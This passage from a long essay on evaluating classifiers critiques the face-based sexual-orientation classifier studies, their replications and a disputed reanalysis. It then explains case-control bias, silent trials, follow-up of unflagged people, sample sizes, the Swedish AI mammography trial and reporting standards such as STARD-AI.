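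Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, researchers at Google and Princeton, argue in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* that who chose the picture matters more than which website it came from. People choose their own pictures on both Facebook and dating sites, and they present themselves in ways they have practised for years. A stronger test would use pictures taken with the same lighting, pose and distance for everyone.

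Kosinski and Wang also point out that people who judged the dating pictures did no better than people in earlier studies who judged standardised laboratory pictures. They conclude that the dating pictures cannot have contained many extra clues, "at least, not to humans". That qualification weakens the argument considerably, because their paper's main claim is that software finds differences that people miss. These could include differences in lighting and style.

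### Two replications

Two researchers have since repeated the work on new collections, and Kosinski and Wang count both as successful replications. In *A Replication Study* (2018), a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, Leuner rebuilt two of the original programs using 20,910 photographs from three dating websites. He added a program that used only a blurred image, a five-by-five grid of coloured squares with no visible eyes or mouth. His results are AUCs, although he calls them accuracies.

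| AUC | Wang and Kosinski, men | Wang and Kosinski, women | Leuner, men | Leuner, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-recognition features, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Face-recognition features, three photographs | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Facial landmarks, one photograph | – | – | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Grid of 25 colours, one photograph | – | – | 0.63 | 0.72 |

All of these values are above 0.5, which supports the basic claim that software can find a difference between self-posted pictures of gay and straight people. For men, though, the drop from 0.81 to 0.68 is large. Under the normal-curve assumption, with a false-positive rate of 10 percent, a program with an AUC of 0.81 would flag 34 of the 70 gay men in a crowd of 1,000, while one with an AUC of 0.68 would flag 19. Both would also flag 93 straight men, so precision would fall from 27 to 17 percent.

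The original program worked better on men, but Leuner's worked better on women. He suggests that his collection included some straight transgender women, whose faces or presentation may have made the straight group easier to distinguish. If he is right, the AUC depended on who happened to use the websites.

Leuner trained new programs on his own pictures, so he tested whether the method works on a second collection, not whether the original program does. A retrained program can learn anything that separates the classes in the new data, which here could include the source website. All the straight people's photographs came from one site. Of the gay people's photographs he downloaded, 90 percent of the men's and 93 percent of the women's came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. If his final selection had similar proportions, a program that recognised the site perfectly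 would have an AUC of about 0.95. His programs scored well below that, so they did not recognise the site reliably, but partial recognition could still have helped them. He acknowledges that websites may compress pictures differently and leave traces that a program can detect.

Other differences between the groups may also have raised the scores. Leuner included people from many countries and several racial groups and, unlike Wang and Kosinski, did not balance the ages of the gay and straight users. If the three websites attracted people of different ages or skin colours, even a grid of 25 colours could reflect some of those differences. He also divided the data at random by photograph and mentions no step that kept one person's pictures together, so leakage may have raised the scores somewhat.

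His most informative result still comes from the blurred images. With one photograph, they gave about the same AUC as the facial landmarks, so a program can get a similar score without any information about the shape of the face. When he reduced each picture to a single colour, the result was barely better than chance.

*Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (Dawei Wang, 2022) tested more directly which parts of a dating picture can be used to predict sexual orientation. Gay users were more likely to wear glasses in their pictures, and gay men posted brighter pictures than straight men. Wang masked each image step by step until only a thin border of background remained, and that border was still enough to classify people better than chance. Three numbers from a blurred picture, the brightness of its red, green and blue, were also enough.

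These results seem to conflict with Kosinski and Wang's claim, made in defence of their classifier, that it used the face and ignored the background. Their evidence is a set of heat maps, which mark the areas of a picture that most affect the score. Both findings could be true, since a background that is informative by itself may add little when the whole face is visible. "Better than chance" can also mean a very small effect. With 4,000 people in each group, an AUC of 0.52 would be clearly distinguishable from chance but nearly useless for identifying anyone.

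Dawei Wang's conclusion partly supports the original warning about privacy. If a picture's border or average colour reveals something, people cannot protect themselves by blurring or masking the picture, so he wants companies and governments to take responsibility. He is more sceptical of the software in his dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022). He lists "shortcut learning" among the problems he found, meaning that a program relies on an easy clue that happens to accompany the label.

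### Faces or habits

A program that detects the shape of the face should work about as well on a passport photograph as on a selfie, but one that detects make-up, glasses or the way people hold a phone should become less accurate when these change. People who disagree about what the program detects therefore also disagree about where it would work.

Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues began with the composite faces that Wang and Kosinski had published, which average many pictures of gay or straight people. The composite straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, while the composite lesbian did not. Both gay composites showed traces of glasses. To check whether these differences were real, they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits.

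The answers largely matched the composites. Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women, and gay men and women wore glasses more often and were more likely to say they liked how they looked in them. Men attracted only to women were 29 percent more likely to work outdoors, which could explain the darker skin that Wang and Kosinski had tentatively linked to testosterone.

The researchers then used the answers to make predictions. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, guessing that the one with eyeshadow was straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither wore it, was right 63 percent of the time. A yes-or-no clue has an AUC of:

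AUC = 0.5 + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) / 2

A figure of 63 percent therefore means the two groups' use of eyeshadow differed by 26 percentage points. Adding six more questions, about make-up, hair length, lipstick, glasses and outdoor work, raised the result to 70 percent. Wang and Kosinski's program had reached 71 percent with one photograph. Guessing that the taller woman was the lesbian was right only 51 percent of the time, even though 10 percent of the lesbians and 5 percent of the straight women were taller than five feet nine.

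This shows that habits alone are informative enough to explain the result for women, but not that the program used them, because two methods can reach the same score in different ways. The seven questions also did not produce a comparable figure for men, for whom the program's AUC was higher.

They attribute the apparent differences in face shape to camera angle. A picture taken from below enlarges the chin and shortens the nose and forehead. They suggest that straight men tend to hold the camera slightly low, straight women hold it high, and gay men and lesbians shoot from directly in front. The composites fit this explanation, since the nostrils are more visible in the composite of straight men than in that of gay men, and less visible in the composite of straight women than in that of lesbians.

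Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs but reply that face shape does too. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women, and few people can change that outline. They add that VGGFace was trained to recognise the same person across different pictures, which should make it rely on fixed features. They also argue that the threat to privacy remains even if the clues come from grooming, because people make many grooming choices unconsciously.

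The point about privacy is convincing for the kind of pictures they studied, but the evidence for shape is weaker. In Leuner's collection, the eyes were the most informative part of the face and the outline was among the least. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also cite experiments by Tom White showing that VGGFace's numbers change with expression and pose. A classifier using those numbers told a happy face from a neutral one 92 percent of the time, and it picked out the faces turned to the right in all 576 test images.

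Leuner ran three tests of the grooming explanation, with mixed results. He first balanced the men's photographs so that half of each group had facial hair. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.68 to 0.67, so facial hair was not the main clue in his data. Balancing the men's photographs for glasses had equally little effect, but about 20 percent of both gay and straight men in his collection wore them, so glasses could have helped the model very little in the first place. Among women, 20 percent of gay women and 4 percent of straight women wore glasses, but he had too few pictures of straight women with glasses to run the test.

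Leuner also measured the correlation between head angle and sexual orientation. For camera height, it was only 0.03 for men and 0.10 for women, which counts against camera height as the main explanation for the program's accuracy on men. For sideways tilt, it was 0.16 for men. Leuner considers this weak, but under the normal-curve assumption it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59, halfway between chance and his program's 0.68. He had already discarded pictures with large vertical angles, so camera height may matter more in an ordinary collection.

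For the third test, Leuner used pairs of pictures in which Agüera y Arcas and his two colleagues had posed as stereotypically straight and gay. Each of his three programs gave both pictures of a person the same label. He calculates a 1 in 512 chance of this happening by luck, but that assumes every label is an independent coin toss. A program that labelled all six pictures straight would also be consistent. Even the program given only 25 colours was consistent, and Leuner notes that the pictures in each pair had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothing.

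A further dispute concerned cause. An early version of Wang and Kosinski's paper claimed "strong support" for the prenatal hormone theory, which attributes sexual orientation to hormone levels in the womb. They used a second network to score how feminine each face looked and found that, on average, gay men's faces were more feminine and lesbians' more masculine. A post on Gelman's blog, *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), summarises the reasoning as a claim that facial features can't be taught, but credits the paper for discussing its limitations in detail.

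Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, object to treating a classifier's accuracy as evidence of a biological cause. They trace the objection to the ancient physician Galen, who complained that people who read character from bodies recorded associations without finding causes. A classifier can be accurate without identifying a cause, because it can use differences in eyeshadow as well as differences in bone structure.

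Kosinski and Wang now write that they did not design the study to explore the prenatal hormone theory and that their findings do not prove it. They still cite the agreement between their findings and the theory as perhaps the most important evidence that their classifier detected real facial differences. But the grooming explanation predicts many of the same differences, including less facial hair on gay men and less make-up on lesbians, so the agreement doesn't show which explanation is right.

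The survey results are a reason to expect worse performance in other populations. Among men under 31, who are common on dating sites, those attracted only to women were 75 percent more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men. The difference was 35 percent in the whole sample, and there was none among men in their forties. Learning to associate a clean-shaven face with being gay would therefore make a program more accurate for young men but not for men of 45. A change in fashion could also make the association useless for young men a few years later, and only splitting the training and test data by period would reveal this.

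### The disputed reanalysis

All of this assumes that the original figures are correct. Gelman published a challenge to them in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (6 December 2024). An anonymous psychologist had sent him a document in which a collaborator reanalysed the data and code that Wang and Kosinski shared online. Gelman wrote that the analysis seemed very careful, but he had not looked at the raw data or run the code himself.

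The critics also challenge how Wang and Kosinski selected their sample. Wang and Kosinski reported removing some users at random so that the gay and straight groups would match in size and age. The critics shuffled the full list of users five million times and applied the same procedure after each shuffle, but never got the published numbers.

| | Published | Range over five million shuffles |
|---|---|---|
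| Gay men | 3,947 | 3,994 to 4,110 |
| Lesbians | 3,441 | 3,760 to 3,846 |

The critics conclude that someone must have put the list in order by hand. Gelman doubts that this is the only explanation, but he agrees that the authors do not seem to have assembled the dataset quite as they described. Another possible explanation is that the shared file differs from the original. According to comments in the code, the authors added a little random noise to the ages and to the numbers describing each face, removed the landmark positions and reordered the "face vectors" to protect people's identities. Noise in the ages could change how many users the age-matching step keeps, though nobody has shown that it would change the counts by this much.

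The more serious finding is that the AUC fell when the critics shuffled the list once, repeated the selection and retrained the program. They used a version of the file from February 2023, and every AUC was below 0.57, compared with 0.81 and 0.71 in the paper. The only warning in the code's comments is that results "may be minimally different", and Gelman remarks that this difference seems more than minimal.

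The order of a list contains no information about anyone's face, so if each person's label and face stay together, shuffling can affect the AUC only by changing which users the selection step keeps. A fall from 0.81 to almost chance would then mean that the published result depended heavily on an unusual selection. If the shuffle moved the labels without the faces, each face would get a random label, and the AUC would fall to about 0.5 even if the original result was sound. It is unclear from the post which of these happened, or whether "reordered" refers to the people or to the numbers within each person's list. Reordering the numbers in the same way for everyone would not lower the AUC.

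A few checks could locate the problem. The first is to run the original code on the unshuffled file and see whether it gives an AUC of about 0.81 for men. The next is to shuffle the list with an identifier attached to every face and label, then retrain on all the users before removing any. If the AUC fell at this stage, the shuffle would have broken the match between faces and labels. If it fell only after the selection step, the selection would be at fault.

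The question raised by the reanalysis remains unresolved. The post contains no reply from Wang or Kosinski, and their author note, last updated in March 2022, predates it. The two replications make a true AUC below 0.57 less likely, but they cannot confirm the 0.81 because they used other pictures and Leuner's had its own confounds.

### False positives in a new population

A model can have the same AUC in a new population and still produce a different number of false positives. The AUC depends on how the model ranks people within a population, but the number of false positives depends on how many people without the outcome score above a fixed threshold. If cameras that took brighter images raised everyone's score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but more people would exceed the threshold.

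The normal curves show how much this can matter. The next table uses the earlier case of 1,000 men, with one photograph of each, to show what happens if every score rises while the threshold stays the same.

| Rise in all scores | AUC | False-positive rate | Gay men flagged | Straight men flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 10% | 34 | 93 | 27% |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.81 | 22% | 47 | 202 | 19% |
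| One standard deviation | 0.81 | 39% | 58 | 362 | 14% |

An outside test that reports only the AUC would not reveal a problem in any of these rows. Researchers therefore need to keep the original threshold and count the false positives in the new population.

The same shift can affect some groups within a population and not others. If a program has learned that gay men post brighter pictures, it will give higher scores to straight men who post bright pictures. Their false-positive rate could be 22 percent, compared with 10 percent for other straight men. If the two groups are equally large, the overall rate is 16 percent, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second.

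In Leuner's collection, 20 percent of gay women and 4 percent of straight women wore glasses in their pictures, so those would be the sensitivity and false-positive rate of a rule that flagged every woman wearing glasses. Among 1,000 women, 50 of them gay, the rule would flag 10 gay women and 38 straight women. In a workplace where 20 percent of straight women also wore glasses in their pictures, it would flag 190 straight women, and precision would fall from 21 to 5 percent. In both places, every false positive would be a straight woman with glasses. Real programs combine many clues, so the difference between straight women with and without glasses would be less extreme, but an overall false-positive rate of 4 percent still would not show it.

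Race is the difference that most needs checking here, because Wang and Kosinski studied only white Americans. They think their findings probably extend to other ethnic groups, since similar biological and cultural factors should affect everyone, but they did not test this. Leuner's collection was more diverse, but he reports his results only by sex, not by race or country. Neither study therefore gives a false-positive rate for straight people of any particular non-white group.

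Measuring these false-positive rates requires many straight participants in each group, but few gay ones. With 400 straight participants in a group, a measured rate of 10 percent has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With 50, the margin is about 8 points, and the test could easily miss a rate that was 50 percent higher in one group than in another.

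## Run the test forward in time on everyone who would be screened

A test on people from a new country or website can still overstate a program's accuracy if the researchers chose those people because they already knew who had the outcome. In actual use, the program screens people who haven't been sorted by outcome, and many of them are hard to classify. A prospective test reproduces these conditions because the researchers fix the model and threshold, screen everyone who comes, and record the outcomes afterwards.

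### Known cases and clean controls

Most of the studies described so far used a case-control design, in which researchers select people known to have the outcome and, separately, people known not to have it. This design makes a rare outcome easier to study but tends to leave out borderline people. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the cases tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which raises sensitivity, and the controls "the healthiest of the healthy", which lowers the false-positive rate.

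The retinal study of autism used an unusually healthy comparison group. Kim and colleagues excluded children with any psychiatric disorder, including ADHD, and those with a neurological illness or an eye disease that might affect the retina. A clinic would see many such children, because parents and teachers refer children who are having difficulties. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors also have to recognise autism combined with ADHD or other disorders, and they call for studies that include those groups.

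In an invented example, a program wrongly flags as autistic 2 percent of children with no condition and 30 percent of non-autistic children who have some other condition. A study whose controls all had no condition would report a false-positive rate of 2 percent. If 15 percent of the non-autistic children at a clinic had another condition, the false-positive rate there would be 6.2 percent. With a sensitivity of 90 percent and a base rate of 1 in 36, precision would fall from 56 to 29 percent.

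Researchers who set the base rate themselves can use Bayes' rule to correct the precision, but they can't use it to work out how many false positives the test would produce among people the study left out.

The mix of cases affects human readers too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared two readings of mammograms (breast X-rays) of 758 women, half of them with cancer, from a Swedish screening programme. When radiologists first read these images among thousands of normal ones, they recalled 61 percent of the women with cancer and 2 percent of the healthy women. Other radiologists, who read only the images of these 758 women, recalled 81 percent of those with cancer and 33 percent of the healthy ones.

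Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the second group gradually noticed how common cancer was on their list and became quicker to suspect it. They also lacked the women's earlier images, which may explain part of the difference. Experts might adjust to how common cancer is in a sample, while a program with a fixed threshold wouldn't, so a claim that software beats experts on a half-and-half sample may not hold in ordinary work.

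### How much the design inflates the results

In *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999) measured the effect of such flaws in 184 studies of 218 medical tests. They compared the studies by their diagnostic odds ratios. This ratio is the odds of a flag among people with the outcome divided by the odds among people without it. A test with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity has odds of 9 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 9 in the second, so its ratio is 81.

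The table shows how many times higher the ratio was in studies with each flaw. Pavlou and colleagues presented these results alongside those of a later analysis of 31 meta-analyses. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, and a value of 1 means no inflation.

| Feature of the study | Lijmer and colleagues | Later analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 3.0 (2.0–4.5) | 4.9 (0.6–37.3) |
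| Different reference tests for different people | 2.2 (1.5–3.3) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| People not enrolled consecutively | 0.9 (0.7–1.1) | 1.5 (1.0–2.1) |
| Threshold chosen after seeing the results | Not studied | 1.3 (0.8–1.9) |
| Some people never checked | 1.0 (0.8–1.3) | 1.1 (0.7–1.7) |

Threefold inflation of the diagnostic odds ratio has a modest effect on sensitivity and specificity. Dividing 81 by 3 gives 27, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84 percent each instead of 90. The difference still matters when the outcome is rare. At a base rate of 1 percent, precision would fall from 8 to 5 percent, and the program would wrongly flag 16 percent of people without the outcome instead of 10 percent.

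The later analysis found a larger effect for severe cases and healthy controls, but its interval is wide enough to include no effect. The last row is misleading for a different reason, which is that leaving some people unchecked usually raises measured sensitivity and lowers measured specificity, and the two errors can cancel out in the odds ratio.

Recent reviews of medical AI disagree about the size of the effect. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programs that detect heart attacks from the heart's electrical signals. Sensitivity was 92.3 percent in the retrospective studies, which used existing records, and 66.2 percent in the prospective ones. Precision was 80.2 and 47.7 percent, respectively. But only three studies were prospective, and they may have included more heart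 attacks that barely change the signal. Sensitivity for those heart attacks was 65 percent across the review.

In *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, programs had a sensitivity of 89 percent on selected patients and 85 percent on unselected ones, and almost the same specificity in both groups. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* found better results in studies whose controls had other diseases than in studies with healthy controls, the reverse of the expected pattern. *Artificial intelligence–enabled histology exhibits comparable accuracy to pathologists in assessing histological remission* found that programs that read tissue samples from patients with ulcerative colitis also did better in prospective studies.

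These reviews compare different programs tested on different patients, so a better program in one group of studies can hide the effect of the design. Dividing every published odds ratio by three would therefore be a poor correction. A reader can't tell from a case-control study how much its design inflated the result, and has to look for a test on the people who would be screened.

### From a fixed threshold to a silent trial

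The researchers first register publicly whom they will screen, what counts as the outcome, how long they will wait for it, and which result would mean the test had failed. Without this record, they could try several outcomes or time limits and report only the one that gave the best result.

They then fix the model and the threshold. If the developer updates the software halfway through, the results before and after the update come from two different programs. In *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* (2022), Font, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues fixed their threshold before testing a program that screens for eye disease, and stated in advance that the program would have to beat a sensitivity of 75 percent and a specificity of 77.5 percent.

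The next step is to enrol everyone eligible, one after another, so that nobody can pick the easy cases. Font and colleagues used existing images, but these came from 2,839 consecutive people at routine workplace check-ups. The 5,918 images included no cases of diabetic retinopathy, one of the main diseases the program was meant to find, which shows how difficult rare outcomes are to study.

To match the rates in the general population, the researchers added 534 images of known cases from other collections, which raised the share of abnormal images from 5.4 to 13.3 percent. The program detected 92 percent of the abnormal images in the enlarged set, but the added cases had two diseases that it detected almost perfectly. The researchers' counts for each disease imply that it found only about 78 percent of the abnormal images from the check-ups. At the published specificity of 86.8 percent, precision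 would be about 52 percent in the enlarged set and 25 percent at the check-ups.

During the test, the researchers hide the program's output from the people who make decisions, which medical researchers call a silent trial. At one hospital, a program predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions of heart patients over six months, and the researchers stored the predictions without showing them to the doctors (*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). They could then compare each prediction with a stay that it had not influenced.

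A silent trial can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a program that predicts kidney blockage in infants. Its AUC had been 0.90, but on new patients it was 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the new patients differed from those in the training data in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent tests. These tests were essential because a program repaired to fit one set of patients needs testing on another.

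Hospitals run silent trials in many different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 but no formal guidelines for conducting them. Readers therefore can't judge much from a claim that a program has passed a silent trial until they know how many people it screened and how the researchers learned each person's outcome.

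### Follow up the people who were not flagged

Checking only the people the program flagged is enough to measure its precision, but not to count the cases it missed.

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have the outcome. It flags 60 of those 100 and 495 of the other 9,900. The measured sensitivity depends on which people the researchers check for the outcome.

| Whom the researchers check | Cases they know of | Measured sensitivity | Measured precision |
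|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged people only | 60 | 60/60 = 100% | 60/555 = 11% |
| Flagged people, plus 10 missed cases that come to light by chance | 70 | 60/70 = 86% | 11% |
| Everyone | 100 | 60/100 = 60% | 11% |

A program that misses 40 percent of cases can thus appear to miss none. Pavlou and colleagues describe a real example from heart scans. Doctors are more likely to send a patient for the definitive test, an X-ray of the arteries, if the scan looks abnormal. Among the patients who had both tests, the scan's sensitivity was 98 percent and its specificity 13 percent. After a statistical correction for the patients who had only the scan, sensitivity was 65 percent and specificity 67 percent.

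Breast screening has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers ran a program on past mammograms. It gave its highest score to 92.7 percent of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 40 percent of the 305 interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. The share for all the cancers was 79.9 percent, so a study that counted only those found at screening would have overstated the program's sensitivity by about 13 percentage points.

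If checking everyone costs too much, researchers can check all the flagged people and a random sample of the rest. In the example above, 9,445 people are not flagged. A random tenth of them would include about 4 of the 40 missed cases, and multiplying by ten gives the right total. But this estimate is rough, because finding 4 cases in the sample is compatible with about 11 to 102 missed cases overall, so the sensitivity could be between 37 and 85 percent. A larger sample of unflagged people would narrow that range.

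The researchers also have to check both groups with the same method and after the same waiting time. If flagged people get a specialist's examination and the others get a questionnaire, the program can seem better than it is, as the second row of the earlier table suggests.

The final report should give the four counts, the number of people who dropped out and the number of images the program couldn't read. Unreadable images are rarely a random selection. In Font and colleagues' study, specialists judged 12 of the 15 unreadable images to show disease. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an unreadable image as an error whatever the person's outcome, which gives a cautious estimate.

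### How many people the test needs

The earlier rule of thumb for a test with no false positives, an upper bound of about 3/*n*, comes from a short calculation. If the true false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives among *n* people without the outcome is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

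Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. One false positive raises it to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*. The table lists how many people without the outcome must be tested to show that the false positive rate is below a given limit.

| Limit to be shown | No false positives | One false positive | Two false positives |
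|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

These are minimum numbers. A program with a true rate of 0.005 percent meets the requirement in the last row, but among 30,000 people it would produce 1.5 false positives on average and have only a 22 percent chance of producing none. Researchers who expect such a rate should plan for a much larger test.

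A test split in the retinal study had about 72 non-autistic participants, so the exact upper bound on the false positive rate is 4.1 percent. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 36 US children is autistic. At that base rate, precision could be as low as 41 percent even if the program found every autistic child. At the worldwide rate they also cite, an estimated 369 per 100,000 people, it could be as low as 8 percent.

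The bound on the false positive rate could be lower, because Kim and colleagues used cross-validation and reported the average of ten models. If those models together tested all 479 non-autistic participants without a mistake, the bound would be 0.6 percent, and precision at a prevalence of 1 in 36 would be at least 82 percent. But neither calculation accounts for the children with other conditions whom the study excluded, or for the different departments that supplied the photographs. The 3/*n* rule covers only chance, and it assumes that the people tested are a random sample of those the program will screen.

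To measure sensitivity, a study needs enough people with the outcome, and when the outcome is rare, this determines the study's size. With 100 cases, a measured sensitivity of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Finding 100 autistic children at a base rate of 1 in 36 means screening 3,600 children, and finding 100 cases of an outcome that affects 1 person in 10,000 means screening a million people.

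### The Swedish breast screening trial

A trial of this size exists for breast cancer, which doctors find in fewer than 1 in 100 women at a given screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to two groups, and later excluded 19. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI program scored each mammogram, assigned it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them.

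The radiologists saw the program's output, so the trial was not silent. It tested radiologists working with the program, and random assignment provided the comparison with what would have happened without it. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) had already reported how many women were recalled for further tests and how many cancers were found. The researchers then counted the interval cancers over the following two years, so they also followed the women who had not been recalled. The false positives, precision and number of interval cancers below are calculated from the published figures.

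| | With the program | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found (true positives) | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers (false negatives) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Precision | 30% | 26% |

The program helped radiologists find 76 more cancers with almost no increase in false positives, and it reduced readings by 44 percent. Even so, 70 percent of the women recalled in the group screened with the program did not have cancer. Because the base rate was below 1 percent, a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent produced more than two false positives for every cancer found.

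The main question the researchers registered was whether the program would lead to more interval cancers, which are the ones screening fails to catch. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20 that the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that the program was not appreciably worse, but not that it was better, because the interval includes 1. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that the program "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12% in the years following".

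The improvement in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but the total was 420 with the program and 355 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in fifty trials. Radiologists using the program found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have come to light later, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that 53 of the 76 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes, and conclude that the program contributes to early detection of relevant cancers. Longer follow-up could show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

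No one could raise these questions from a single accuracy figure, because they depend on knowing what happened to the women who were told their mammograms were normal.

### Comparing faces with mammograms

Kosinski and Wang compare their 91 percent for men with 85 percent for mammograms. Their figure is an AUC, so a fair comparison has to put both methods at the same false-positive rate. The next table does this for 1,000 people, 70 of whom have the outcome. It uses the Swedish group with the program for mammograms and the normal-curve assumption for faces.

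| Method | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography with the program | 1.5% | 80% | 56 | 14 |
| Five photographs of each man (AUC 0.91) | 1.5% | 39% | 27 | 14 |
| One photograph of each man (AUC 0.81) | 1.5% | 18% | 12 | 14 |

For the same number of false flags, mammography finds twice as many cases as the classifier with five photographs and more than four times as many as the classifier with one. The classifier would need an AUC of about 0.98 to match mammography.

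The Swedish result is favourable to mammography because it involved a program and often two radiologists. But a single radiologist also does better than the classifier. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers more than 250,000 consecutive Danish mammograms. The first radiologist to read each one had a sensitivity of 63.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 2.2 percent. At the same false-positive rate, the classifier with five photographs would have a sensitivity of about 45 percent.

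The real gap is probably larger. The mammography figures come from women who attended ordinary screening, with two years of follow-up. The classifier's figures come from a sample of dating-website users with equal numbers of gay and straight people and no bisexual people. Kosinski and Wang's warning about privacy doesn't depend on the comparison, since a list with 27 gay men among 41 names could do great harm. But a reader who sees only the two percentages could think that the classifier has been tested the way mammography has, when nobody has done such a test.

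### What a test of future crime would require

Both criminality studies used pictures of people whom the authorities had already arrested, convicted or listed as wanted, so neither tested a prediction. To test whether a face predicts crime, researchers would have to photograph a large group of people, score them with a fixed program, and wait to see who commits a crime.

A government could manage a study of this size, but a small research group could not. If 0.36 percent of men received a first conviction each year, researchers would have to follow about 28,000 men for a year to see 100 first convictions. They would also have to keep track of men who moved away or died, and measure offences that never reached a court, for example through confidential surveys.

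Keeping the scores secret from the police is the harder requirement, because police who know them can change the outcome that the test is measuring. Suppose a program flags 1,000 of 10,000 people at random, and 5 percent of both flagged and unflagged people commit an offence. The police catch 30 percent of unflagged offenders but 60 percent of flagged offenders, because they watch flagged people more closely.

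| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Offenders | 50 (5%) | 450 (5%) |
| Arrested | 30 (3%) | 135 (1.5%) |

Flagged people look twice as dangerous as the others in the arrest records, although the program selected them at random. If its developers then retrained it on those arrests, it could learn to repeat its earlier selections.

Acting on a flag can also make a program look less accurate than it is. If 200 of 1,000 flagged people would have offended and a support scheme stopped 100 of them, those 100 would be counted as false positives, and the measured precision would be 10 percent instead of 20.

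Sealing the scores until the follow-up ends solves both problems. For medicine, *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials, which study a program without affecting decisions, followed by randomised trials of whether using it improves outcomes. For crime, the randomised trial would mean taking some action for a random half of the flagged people and none for the rest. Outcomes in the half left alone would show how well the program predicts, and the difference in outcomes between the halves would show what the action achieves.

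Such a trial would be hard to justify. In Sweden, women in both groups received a recognised form of screening, and a false positive usually led to further tests. A trial of crime prediction would expose innocent people to suspicion to test a program that there is so far no good reason to think works. Even a silent trial would create a list of supposed future criminals that the police or a court might demand to see. An ethics committee could reasonably refuse permission. The claim would then remain untested, and accuracy measured on old photographs could not replace the missing evidence.

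### What reporting standards make visible

Medical researchers have agreed on checklists that help readers find many of the flaws described above. Three recent ones deal with AI.

| Standard | Used for | What it makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | Reports of diagnostic accuracy | Where the people and images came from, how the data were divided, who dropped out, what served as the reference label, and the four counts |
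| TRIPOD+AI | Reports of models that predict a diagnosis or a future event | How the researchers built the model, how many people and outcomes they had, and how well its probabilities matched what happened |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers judging a prediction model | Whether the choice of people, labels or analysis is likely to have biased the result, and whether the people resemble those the model is meant for |

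The first two list what researchers should disclose, while PROBAST+AI helps others judge how a study was done. A study can follow a reporting checklist and still have a flawed design. Kim and colleagues followed the original STARD guideline and reported that the two groups' photographs came from different departments. The guideline didn't prevent that choice, but readers can see it and take it into account when judging the perfect score.

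## Choose a threshold and a metric that count the cost of errors

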